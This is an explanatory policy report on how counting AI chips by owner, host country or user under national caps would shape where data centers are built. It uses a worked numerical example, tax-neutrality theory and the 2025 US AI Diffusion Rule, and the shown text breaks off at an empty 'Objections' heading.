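# How counting AI chips by owner or by host country affects where data centers are built

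## What it means to charge a chip to a country

A national cap on AI chips limits the computing capacity that one country may hold. Several states could agree on caps in a treaty, or one state could impose them on others through its export rules. People propose capping chips because officials can find and count them. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of specialized processors in buildings that draw megawatts of electricity, and that these processors and buildings are easier to observe than data or code.

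A cap on a country's chips can't be applied until someone decides which chips count toward it. A chip that an American company owns and uses in Ohio clearly counts toward the United States' total. But many chips are located in one country and owned by a company from another, so the drafters of a cap need a rule for deciding which country's total includes them.

Suppose an American cloud company fills a data center in Malaysia with AI chips and rents all of them to a Chinese developer. Under a host rule, the chips count toward the country where they are located, which is Malaysia. Under an owner rule, they count toward the country where the owner's ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters, which is the United States. Under a user rule, they count toward the country of the company that uses their computing power, whoever owns or houses them, which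 is China. A treaty could also use a dual count, which charges chips to both the owner's country and the host country when the two differ. These chips would then count toward both the American and Malaysian totals.

The example is realistic. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, listed a 473-megawatt (MW) site at Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, among the five largest known AI data centers by power. Chinese companies also rent chips in Southeast Asia, and a later section covers the scale.

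International law provides a basis for both the host rule and the owner rule. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the territorial principle, by which a state may regulate what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle, by which it may regulate its own people and companies even when they act abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues regard territorial jurisdiction as easier to enforce, since other states may contest a law that reaches into their territory. They add that cloud companies must still obey their home governments. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American law enforcement can demand data that a US company holds in any country. A user rule is harder to enforce than either, because inspectors would need to see rental contracts, and a contract can pass to a new tenant in another country without any chips moving.

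Chips differ widely in speed, so counting them under either rule requires a common unit. Most figures in this field use the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2023. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Both units use the manufacturer's peak figures, and two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently in practice.

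### Owner, operator and tenant

A data center often involves four companies. One owns the building, another owns the chips, an operator runs the machines, and a tenant pays to use them. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, a report that Epoch AI quotes in its list of AI clusters described a plan in which Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. The developer Crusoe was also involved. Epoch AI now names Oracle as the owner, although the site carries OpenAI's name. All of these companies are American and so is the site, so every counting rule would charge the chips to the United States. If the site were in Johor and the tenant came from a third country, the result would depend on whether the rule counted chips by site, owner, operator or tenant, and its drafters would have to specify which.

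Even ownership can be unclear. Some of the capacity that Epoch AI credits to technology companies belongs partly to data center developers or outside investors, through joint ventures and special-purpose companies, and some of it serves as collateral for loans. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally and warns readers against using its figures for financial analysis. A treaty would need stricter rules for cases such as chips bought by a company that is half owned by an American company and half by a Gulf state's investment fund.

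Many AI chips are used by tenants rather than by their owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic 1.19 million. Both companies own very little of that hardware. Together they were using roughly a seventh of the world's AI computing capacity, assuming a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. But both rent mainly from American cloud companies, so most of this capacity would count as American under either an owner rule or a user rule. The two rules give different results only when the tenant and the owner come from different countries.

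### How far ownership and location diverge

Counted by owner, most AI computing capacity is American. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest hyperscalers, held 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent offshore. China's share would therefore be larger under a user rule, but the ownership data don't show how much larger.

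These ownership figures don't show where the chips are. The newest AI-specific estimate of location is more than a year old. According to Epoch AI, the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China contained 15%. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI chip.) Broader measures put the American share lower. TechInsights' *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* gives 55% of hyperscale capacity for the third quarter of 2025, up from 52% three years earlier, and Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* gives 43% of all data center capacity. These measures include a lot of ordinary computing, from web hosting to company records, so the GPU cluster figure is the closest to what a cap on AI chips would count.

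China's share is 15% by location but 5% by ownership. Foreign-owned chips in China are unlikely to explain the gap, given US export controls. More likely, the two datasets cover different chips, and the world's stock grew quickly in the seven months between them. For anyone drafting a cap, an error of that size would matter as much as the choice of counting rule.

The American share is high on both measures, so the totals hide most of the divergence, which is easier to see outside the United States. In mid-2024, for the study already mentioned, Richardson and colleagues used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They checked the results by hand, searched further where the tool returned nothing clear, and found 775 existing or planned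 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Where they could, they recorded the nationality of each project's operator, meaning the company that ran the site or sold cloud services from it.

American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the investment value, which Richardson and colleagues use as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the shares were 27% and 56%. Operators from the project's own country accounted for only 11% of the value, and Chinese operators outside China accounted for about 1%.

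The authors then combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the capacity within reach of American law, by territory or by nationality, to 76%, or 80% with the figure for AI projects. If a treaty counted by operator instead of by host, about a fifth to a quarter of the world's capacity would therefore be added to the American account. However, the 54% describes hyperscale data centers in general. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of three-quarters for GPU clusters, the same arithmetic gives 89%, and the shift shrinks to 14 percentage points, which is still nearly three times the share that all Chinese companies own.

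These numbers are uncertain. No operator could be identified for 36% of the investment value, much of it perhaps in projects that had yet to choose one. Among projects with a known operator, the American share rises to about 75%. The search question probably turned up state-backed projects more readily than ordinary commercial ones, and public information on China is thin. An operator is also not always the owner of the chips. The list of American operators includes Equinix, which mostly rents out space and power to customers who bring their own machines, and an owner rule would assign those machines to the customer's country. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects, and the headline figure was still 48% when Richardson and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026. Epoch AI's ownership data, which come from chip sales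 rather than project announcements, also show a large American share, with the five hyperscalers at 71% even without SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and other American owners.

### Ordinary reasons for choosing a site

A counting rule can change where a company builds a data center only if it outweighs the company's existing reasons for choosing a site. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) makes the fullest recent attempt to put a dollar value on those reasons, using a financial model that estimates the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data center in each of ten countries. Speed matters most in the model, where a one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, losing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million, and cooling in a hot climate costs only $60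 million. Wages and land matter little, because chips and other computing equipment make up most of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These are medians for favorable locations, such as Texas rather than California, and the researchers trust the ordering more than any single figure.

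The leading sites are close, with the Emirates only 3.5% ahead of the United States before any allowance for war. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene imply about 124,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW, so the Emirati advantage is worth very roughly $2,800 per H100-equivalent and a year's delay about $4,400. If a binding cap made permission to hold a chip worth more than these amounts, it could reverse the ranking of two good sites. The permission would have to be worth far more to move a company from Texas to a place with no spare power.

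Local opposition has also become a constraint on building data centers in the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that some counties have moratoriums on new data centers and some legislatures are advancing statewide ones, while governments abroad offer subsidies and quick permits. So far this has not driven the industry out. According to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026), fifteen of the twenty largest hyperscale locations are in the United States, two more than in 2024, and capacity in Texas grew by 71% in a year. Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore have slipped down the ranking because of local constraints, and Johor, across the strait from Singapore, is among the fastest-growing locations. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity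 Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) forecasts that the United States will keep well over half of the world's operational data center capacity for the next five years.

Companies like to place the chips that answer queries near their customers, because a service such as a voice assistant feels slow if its server is far away. Training can happen almost anywhere. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that developers outside the United States could usually send training jobs to American data centers without losing much performance, which helped to keep the most advanced chips there. A counting rule should therefore affect where training capacity is built first.

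At least in the Gulf, cheap energy attracts data centers but security risks deter them. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, according to Brookings. In the model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a prolonged war that causes a year's delay and makes insurance expensive moves the Emirates from first place to sixth, 7.8% behind the United States. Owners also worry about theft of chips and trained models, and about host governments that can legally demand data.

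Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, suggest that Microsoft and Oracle choose data center sites based on regulation and tax incentives, while Google and Meta look for renewable energy and network connections. The evidence is weak because they inferred these preferences from company reports, policy documents and news coverage with the help of a language model. If they are right, some owners would react to a counting rule sooner than others.

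### Where chips could go

Relocation mostly means building the next data center somewhere else, or installing replacement chips at a different site when the old ones wear out, which happens every three to six years. Owners seldom ship existing servers.

Chips moving to a non-member, a state that has not accepted the caps, would do the most damage to a system of caps. Under a host rule, those chips count toward no cap, so the world total can grow without limit. A company might instead build in an allied member state that has room under its own cap. The chips then count toward the ally's cap and the world total stays within the sum of the caps, although the ally's unused allowance becomes real capacity. Chips might also return home under an owner rule, which removes the advantage of building abroad because a foreign site uses as much of the home allowance as a domestic one. A dual count puts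 the foreign site at a disadvantage whenever the host's cap is also full. Governments that want data centers on their own soil would object to that.

The strength of these pulls is hard to observe directly because no national cap on chip holdings appears to be in force as of October 2026. Brookings' August account of what limits construction covers power, permits, equipment, labor and local moratoriums, but mentions no such cap. The closest precedent was the country quotas in the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US government abandoned before companies had to comply. The evidence therefore has to come from export controls that depended on a chip's location or a customer's headquarters, limits on other industries that could move, and an arms treaty that counted weapons by owner and by host.

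## A worked example: one company, three sites and three counting rules

This example uses three invented countries and made-up figures, and a "chip" means one H100-equivalent. A and its ally B are members, so both have accepted caps on their chips, and N is a non-member. Companies from A own 10 million chips, with 8 million in A, 1.5 million in B and 0.5 million in N. Companies from B own 1 million, all in B, and companies from N own none.

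### The accounts

The same 11 million chips produce different national totals under each rule.

| Rule | Charged to A (millions) | Charged to B (millions) | In N, under no cap (millions) | Total for A and B (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host rule | 8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Owner rule | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Dual count | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

Under the dual count, the totals for A and B add up to more chips than exist, because the 1.5 million that A's companies keep in B count toward both countries. If A's cap is 9 million, A can add another million chips under the host rule, but it is already a million over the cap under the owner rule or the dual count.

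If A's companies move 1 million chips from A to B, A's count under the host rule falls to 7 million, B's rises to 3.5 million, and their joint total stays at 10.5 million. If the chips go to N instead, the joint total falls to 9.5 million, although the world still has 11 million chips. A's companies can then install 1 million new chips in A, which brings the world total to 12 million without raising A's or B's count above its level before the move.

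Neither move changes any country's count under the owner rule, but a sale does. If A's companies sell 1 million of their chips in A to a company from B, A's count drops to 9 million and B's rises to 2 million, even though the chips stay in A. Under the dual count, that sale doesn't lower A's count, because A still hosts the chips. Moving them to B or N doesn't lower it either, because A's companies still own them.

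### What permission to hold a chip is worth

Companies will go to this trouble only if A's cap costs them enough. The usual measure of that cost is the shadow price, which is what a company would pay for permission to hold one more chip under the cap. It is zero while the number of chips is below the cap. If the government sells permits or lets companies trade them, their market price is the shadow price. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a proposal of this sort by Larsen and colleagues, in which countries cap their total production of computing hardware and sell tradable permits to the highest bidder. Without a market, nobody can observe the shadow price, but companies still lose the profit they would have made on chips they aren't allowed to install. A company that received its permits free bears the cost too, because it can't sell a permit it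 uses or apply it to another chip.

Suppose a company from A is choosing a site for its next chips and is too small to affect the price of permits. Without a cap, each chip would earn it $5,000 a year in A, $4,500 in B and $3,800 in N. The company can also transfer ownership of the chips to a foreign company and lease them back, which costs $600 per chip per year in fees and the foreign owner's margin. Let *p* be the shadow price of A's cap, per chip per year.

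Under the host rule, a chip earns $5,000 − *p* in A, or the full $4,500 in B if B's cap has room. The company therefore moves to B when *p* exceeds $500. If B's cap is full or its government refuses the chips, the company compares A with N and moves to N when *p* exceeds $1,200.

Under the owner rule, the company earns $5,000 − *p* in A, $4,500 − *p* in B and $3,800 − *p* in N. Because *p* is the same at every site, the company stays in A however high *p* goes. If it sells the chips and leases them back, it earns $5,000 − $600 = $4,400, which is more than $5,000 − *p* once *p* exceeds $600. This works only if the new owner's country has no cap or still has room under its cap.

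Under the dual count, the company has to change both the owner and the site. A chip in B with an owner from B earns $4,500 − $600 = $3,900, so the change is worthwhile when *p* exceeds $1,100. If B is closed, the only remaining option is a chip in N with an owner from N. It earns $3,200, so the change is worthwhile when *p* exceeds $1,800.

| Rule | How the company escapes A's cap | Threshold for *p* if B has room | Threshold for *p* if B is closed |
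|---|---|---|---|
| Host rule | Puts the chips abroad and keeps them | $500 | $1,200 |
| Owner rule | Sells the chips, leases them back and leaves them in A | $600 | $600 |
| Dual count | Puts the chips abroad and sells them | $1,100 | $1,800 |

To state the general conditions, let *a*, *b* and *n* be the yearly profit per chip in A, B and N. Let *c* be the cost of selling and leasing back, and let *q* be the shadow price of B's cap.

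- Under the host rule, B beats A when *p* − *q* > *a* − *b*, and N beats A when *p* > *a* − *n*.
- Under the owner rule, a sale to a company from B pays when *p* − *q* > *c*, and a sale to a company from N pays when *p* > *c*.
- Under the dual count, the company leaves for B when *p* − *q* > (*a* − *b*) + *c*, and for N when *p* > (*a* − *n*) + *c*.

Under the host rule and the dual count, N becomes a better refuge than B once *q* exceeds *b* − *n*, which is $700 here. B can therefore become too expensive well before its government stops accepting chips. The company will start avoiding the host rule sooner than the owner rule if moving a chip costs less than transferring its title, and later if it costs more.

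These alternatives also limit how high *p* can go. If most companies in A had the same profits as this one and N could take any number of chips, *p* could not stay above $1,200 under the host rule, because companies would leave rather than pay more. Tightening A's cap further would only send more chips to N. *p* could remain higher only if many companies in A had strong reasons to stay, such as nearby customers who need quick answers.

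Under a user rule, neither selling the chips and leasing them back nor moving them would lower A's count, because the company would still be using them. A cloud company that rents its chips out could still lower the count by finding tenants from other countries.

### How realistic the numbers are

The thresholds are small compared with what a chip earns. Over a year of continuous use, $500 is about 6 cents an hour and $1,800 is about 21 cents. The price tracker Silicon Data put the rent of an H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 by August, according to the Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Other estimates of the rise are lower. In The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*, Silicon Data's chief executive says rents for the H100 and the older A100 had risen about 20% since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks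 Higher Overnight* reports a 35% rise for the H100, based on a different index.

A general rise in rents raises *p* but doesn't change the thresholds. An extra 10 cents an hour adds $876 a year to the profit on a chip in A, B or N, so the gaps between the sites stay the same. The chip that A's cap forbids is now worth up to $876 more, which is more than the gap between A and B. A cap that caused no companies to move in January could therefore cause some to move by August, even if the treaty hasn't changed.

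The gap between real sites is harder to estimate. Over a chip's life of three to six years, $500 a year adds up to $1,500 to $3,000, roughly the size of the Emirates' lead over the United States in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but that lead favors the foreign site. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models where future data centers would go if owners followed cheap energy and land, and capacity in that model also moves out of the established hubs in the United States and Europe, mostly to Canada, the Nordic countries, the Arabian Peninsula and Latin America. Where the foreign site is already better, companies build there even without a cap, and a host rule leaves those chips out of the home country's count. A's 2 million chips abroad may be there for this reason.

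The $600 for a sale and leaseback could be much too high, since AI companies already raise money by having other firms own the chips they use. Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI's Second Data Center* (2026) describes a fund, managed by Valor Equity Partners, that bought $5.4 billion of data center equipment, including Nvidia GB200 chips, and leased it to a subsidiary of xAI. According to a summary by the asset manager State Street, the lease is for five years and the purchase was funded with $3.5 billion of debt and $1.9 billion of equity. *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia and six financial companies announced platforms in August 2026 meant to raise more than $500 billion, partly through independent vehicles that buy chips and lease them to AI companies.

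A company that leases its chips anyway would pay only the extra cost of leasing from a foreign owner, and the owner rule's threshold would fall toward that amount. The xAI deal didn't move any chips from one country's count to another's, because the fund manager and the company leasing the chips are both American. A foreign owner would also add risks, such as its government ordering it to take the chips back, so *c* would probably not fall to zero.

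### The same problem in taxation

Economists have argued since the 1960s over whether to tax a company's profits where it earns them or where it has its headquarters, which closely resembles the choice of how to count chips under a cap. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* treats the sale of computing permits as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a payment to citizens, and argues that selling permits before anyone builds makes the charge harder to evade. In the example, that holds only if companies can't build, or find an owner, in a place that requires no permit.

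A host rule works like a source-based tax, which a company pays on its profits in the country where it invests. An owner rule works like a residence-based tax, which a company pays to its home country on its worldwide profits. Griffith, Hines and Sørensen, in *International Capital Taxation*, a survey completed in 2008, point out that companies can avoid source-based taxes by investing abroad and residence-based taxes by moving their headquarters. The example estimates what it would cost the company to avoid a host rule by building abroad, and to avoid an owner rule by transferring only the chips to a foreign owner, which is cheaper than moving its headquarters.

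Tax economists describe these incentives with several kinds of neutrality, which Hines (2003) explains in *Testimony before the Senate Finance Committee*. A tax system has capital export neutrality if an investor pays the same total rate wherever it invests. The owner rule has this property because it reduces profit by *p* at every site, so the company still picks the site that was best before the cap. A tax system has capital import neutrality if all investors in a given place pay the same rate, wherever they come from. The host rule has this property because a company from B needs the same permission for chips in A as a local company does.

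In taxation, the two can both hold only if rates and tax bases are the same everywhere. For chips, the shadow prices would have to be equal. A and B could make *p* equal to *q* by letting companies trade permits across the border, which would remove the host rule's bias toward B. N would still attract data centers because it has no cap and so no permit price.

*Evaluating International Tax Reform* (Desai and Hines, 2003) added capital ownership neutrality, which requires that taxes not distort who owns which assets. This matters because the same asset can be more productive under one company's ownership than another's. Desai and Hines find that the requirement is met if every country exempts its companies' foreign income, or if every country taxes that income and gives credit for taxes paid abroad. The parallel for counting chips would be a host rule everywhere or an owner rule everywhere.

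Yet in the example the owner rule causes a sale that nobody would otherwise make. The tax analysis doesn't account for this because, as Hines says, it concerns who owns a given volume of business and leaves out how taxes affect the size of each country's companies. If A's companies had to own exactly 10 million chips, an equal charge on each chip would give them no reason to prefer one to another. But a cap is meant to change how many chips they own, and selling a chip to a foreign buyer removes it from A's count.

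The host rule fits ownership neutrality better, because A's companies gain nothing by selling. But Hines concedes that the case for ownership neutrality is weaker when plant and equipment can move in response to tax rates, because source-based taxes can then draw too much investment into low-tax countries. This concession applies to new chips, which are also movable equipment.

The dual count roughly resembles what Hines calls national neutrality, under which a government taxes foreign income and lets companies deduct foreign taxes only as a cost. He describes this as a form of double taxation that discourages investment abroad. In the example, a chip that A's company keeps in B earns $4,500 − *p* − *q*, compared with $5,000 − *p* at home, so the foreign site's disadvantage grows from $500 to $500 + *q*.

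Tax data support the direction of these effects. Hines reports that investors from Japan and Britain, which gave credit for American state taxes, concentrated their US investments in high-tax states, while investors from Germany, France, the Netherlands and Australia, which exempted income from US investments, concentrated theirs in low-tax states. If some members counted chips by owner and others by host, their companies might sort themselves in the same way, with companies whose chips are counted by host taking the sites with spare room.

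Hines also compares Japanese and American companies in developing countries. Japan had agreements with some of these countries that let its companies keep the tax breaks they were offered, while the United States in effect taxed the breaks away. Japanese companies' investment was 140% higher where such an agreement applied. B's spare allowance is a similar benefit, which A's companies can use under a host rule but not under an owner rule. The comparison controls for other factors, but Japanese and American companies may differ in ways that it missed.

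How ownership rules treat partly owned ventures matters too. After a 1986 law raised the tax cost of foreign ventures in which Americans held between 10% and 50%, American participation in international joint ventures fell sharply. A cap that treated half-owned data centers harshly could have the same effect on them.

It is less clear how large such reactions would be. Hines told the Senate that ownership and business activity are highly sensitive to taxation. The later survey, which he co-wrote, says more cautiously that the evidence doesn't show precisely how strongly real investment reacts to a change in tax. Weisbach (2015), in *The Use of Neutralities in International Tax Policy*, objects to the whole approach because a neutrality identifies a possible distortion without measuring it, and because the neutralities can't all hold at once. His objection seems right for caps too. Knowing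 that a host rule lacks export neutrality is of little use to a negotiator who doesn't know whether *p* is likely to be $50 or $5,000.

### What the example leaves out

The company in the example picks its site freely, but in practice governments often make that choice. The Next Web counts more than 500 American jurisdictions that restrict or ban data centers, and the company could not build there at any shadow price. Governments would also react to the counting rule. Under a host rule, each foreign-owned chip in B uses up part of B's allowance, so B might turn such chips away to save the allowance for its own companies. Under an owner rule, B could host those chips without using any of its allowance.

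The per-chip figures also leave out costs that don't depend on the number of chips. Griffith and colleagues note that some investments are "lumpy": a company must commit a large sum or nothing. If a site in B cost an extra $20 million a year whatever its size, a company with 100,000 chips there would need *p* to exceed $700 rather than $500, and one with 20,000 chips would need it to exceed $1,500, so large companies would leave first. Changing a company's nationality is also a fixed cost. At a *p* of $300, too low to justify selling any chips in the example, a company with 2 million chips could save $600 million a year by moving its headquarters to a country outside the caps.

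Chips already in use are harder to move than new ones. If shipping and reinstalling a chip costs $2,000, including lost output, and the chip has two years of useful life left, the move adds $1,000 a year. The host rule's threshold for B then rises from $500 to $1,500. Griffith and colleagues note that, in general, such costs cause capital to leave a taxed country gradually. Ownership can change while the machines keep running, so chips could leave the home account much faster under an owner rule than under a host rule.

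Finally, the example takes the caps as given, although negotiators would consider how chips might move when setting them. If they expected a host rule to send a million chips from A to B, they could set B's cap at 2.5 million, the number it already hosts. B would then have no room for more chips from the first day, and the company would stay in A until *p* reached $1,200. Companies and governments would also prepare for the rule. If each country's cap depended on its count at the time of signing, a government expecting a host rule would want more chips in the country before then, while one expecting an owner rule would want its companies to buy more chips by that date.

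## The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025: country quotas and limits on where companies build

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that gave most countries a quota of AI chips and limited how much capacity approved companies could build abroad. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply. Which limit applied depended on both where the chips were located and where the company was headquartered.

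The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out the rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips, including those made abroad with American technology, to any country, but granted exceptions. It also controlled exports of the trained parameters of the largest closed AI models.

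### Three groups of countries

The bureau gave the easiest terms to the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It favored these countries because their governments had measures against diversion (the illegal transfer of chips) and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. A company from a favored country could buy chips for a data center in any favored country without a license, once it had promised not to pass the chips on to companies from elsewhere.

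Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, remained almost entirely shut out, as did Macau. The bureau's default was to deny their applications and those of their companies' foreign subsidiaries.

Every other country fell into a middle group and received a quota. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same group as Yemen.

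The exception for favored countries applied only when both the data center and the company's headquarters were in those countries. A Malaysian company building in Germany still needed a license, although the bureau planned to approve such applications by default.

### Which chips used up a country's quota

Each middle-group country could receive 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents, over the three years from 2025 to 2027. The quota was the same for every country in the group, from India to the smallest state. A government that gave the US security assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100%. The bureau would approve licenses by default until a country reached its quota, and deny them afterwards.

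The bureau planned to add up the chip capacity it licensed for each destination, starting in 2025, and subtract the capacity of chips that broke, got lost or moved elsewhere. This method counted ordinary licensed chips by host country, but it left out several kinds of shipment.

One exemption, for small orders, let any buyer outside the embargoed countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, which CSIS converts to 1,699 H100-equivalents. The bureau applied this limit to the buyer's ultimate parent, so a company couldn't get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Even so, thirty unrelated buyers using the full exemption could have imported as many chips in one year as the quota allowed in three.

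Chips for approved companies didn't count either, and there were two kinds of approval:

- **Universal Validated End User.** This was for companies from favored countries. One authorization let a company build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries, within the siting ratios described below.
- **National Validated End User.** Companies from any country outside the embargoed group could apply, but they needed a separate authorization for each country where they wanted to build. Each authorization had its own ceiling, which rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

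The Bureau of Industry and Security set the national ceilings so that a company's cluster would stay about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. The bureau's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives the example of a company that imports chips under ordinary licenses and later receives a national authorization. The chips imported under those licenses count against the host country's quota, while chips imported under the authorization count only against the company's own ceiling.

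| Chips installed in a middle-group country | Used up the country's quota? | Limit that applied instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licensed shipment | Yes | None |
| Small order | No | About 1,700 H100-equivalents per buyer per year |
| Owner with a national authorization | No | Up to 320,000 H100-equivalents per company in that country by 2027 |
| Owner with a universal authorization | No | 7% of the owner's worldwide capacity |

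The quota therefore didn't cap the number of chips in a country. Two Malaysian companies with national authorizations could together have held 640,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia in 2027, almost thirteen times the national quota.

### Who had to apply

When different companies owned the building, owned the chips and ran the machines, the owner of the chips had to apply for authorization. A separate operator needed its own authorization, which had to be universal if the chips were covered by a universal authorization. A Malaysian company couldn't get a universal authorization, so an American company that held one couldn't have a Malaysian company operate its chips in Johor. The building's owner needed no authorization, but might have to sign assurances about what it controlled, such as physical security.

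Who rented the chips mattered much less. An approved company couldn't train the largest closed models (those that took more than 10²⁶ operations) in a middle-group country, or rent out capacity for such training to companies from outside the favored group. It could still rent chips to those companies for running finished models. The rule thus worked as a user rule only for the biggest training runs.

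### The siting ratios

A supplement to the regulation lists the conditions for approved companies, including the ratios. A company with a universal authorization could install no more than 25% of its AI computing capacity outside the favored countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. If it was headquartered in the United States, it also had to keep at least half its capacity there. The Bureau of Industry and Security measured capacity in TPP and counted all chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

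The legal text applies the 50% home minimum only to US companies with a universal authorization, though CSIS describes it as a duty of US companies in general. A US company that built only in favored countries could have skipped the authorization and put most of its chips in Germany. A German company with the authorization had no home minimum and could have built everything in Texas.

Unlike a fixed cap, a ratio lets a company add chips abroad as it grows. A company at the 7% limit in Malaysia could install one more chip there for about every 13 it added elsewhere. A company also needed sites in at least four middle-group countries to reach the 25% limit, which encouraged companies to spread out their foreign sites.

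### A US cloud company and a Malaysian rival

Suppose a US cloud company with a universal authorization owns 1 million H100-equivalents. It has 600,000 in the United States, 340,000 in Germany and 60,000 in Malaysia, and wants to add 100,000 more. Its total would then be 1.1 million, so it would have to keep at least 550,000 in the United States and could have at most 77,000 in Malaysia.

The company can put all 100,000 new chips in the United States. It can also put them all in Germany, which would bring its foreign capacity to 500,000. But the rule allows only 17,000 in Malaysia, so the other 83,000 have to go elsewhere, whatever Malaysia's advantages in power or price.

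The company could make room for one more chip in Malaysia by adding 13 at other sites. If the Malaysian chip earned $500 a year more than one at the next best site, this would be profitable only if each of the 13 lost less than about $38 a year. Under the ratio, the company would mostly have moved chips it already planned to buy, rather than buying more.

Without an authorization, the company could import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year into Malaysia. It would need ordinary licenses for the rest, and those chips would count against Malaysia's quota. The regulation is unclear about what happens once the quota is full, because one paragraph presumes approval for companies from favored countries and the next calls for denying further shipments to a country that has reached its limit.

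Suppose a Malaysian company wants 200,000 H100-equivalents in Johor. With ordinary licenses, it could get at most 50,000 over three years, and only if no one else in Malaysia used the quota. With a national authorization, its ceiling would be about 170,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and 220,000 in the third, so it could complete the site in the second half of that year. It would first have to pass a security review and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain. CSIS expected the removal to be costly because many companies in the middle group had bought Chinese equipment for its low price.

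The Malaysian company could also rent chips from an American one. A US cloud company with a universal authorization could install them in Johor without using any of Malaysia's quota, as long as it stayed within its own 7% limit. The host quota didn't apply to approved owners, so leasing from a foreign one would have avoided it, just as leasing from a foreign owner avoided an owner rule in the worked example.

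Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud companies owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all five had held universal authorizations, they could have installed about 1 million in Malaysia, twenty times its quota. The rule would probably have affected who owned the chips in a country like Malaysia more than how many were there.

### The case for keeping capacity at home and among allies

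The bureau argued that any export of advanced chips or models raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is reputable and the country is an ally. Chinese companies had already bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to public reports the bureau considered credible. It wanted the largest clusters, those able to train the most advanced models, to be built where that risk was lowest. Slower diffusion would also give governments time to understand each generation of models before the largest clusters spread.

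But the bureau also accepted that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad, and that much of AI's economic benefit would be lost if foreign companies couldn't get chips. It therefore chose ratios and authorizations over a ban.

CSIS adds that countries attracting cloud companies with cheap power and subsidies may not share American security priorities. Under a siting ratio, companies can't use cost alone to decide where most of their capacity goes.

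In *Silent Saboteurs*, Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, infers that the US government also aimed to bind other countries to American technology before China made enough chips to offer an alternative. It could do this by making foreign data centers depend on American chips and security standards.

### Objections

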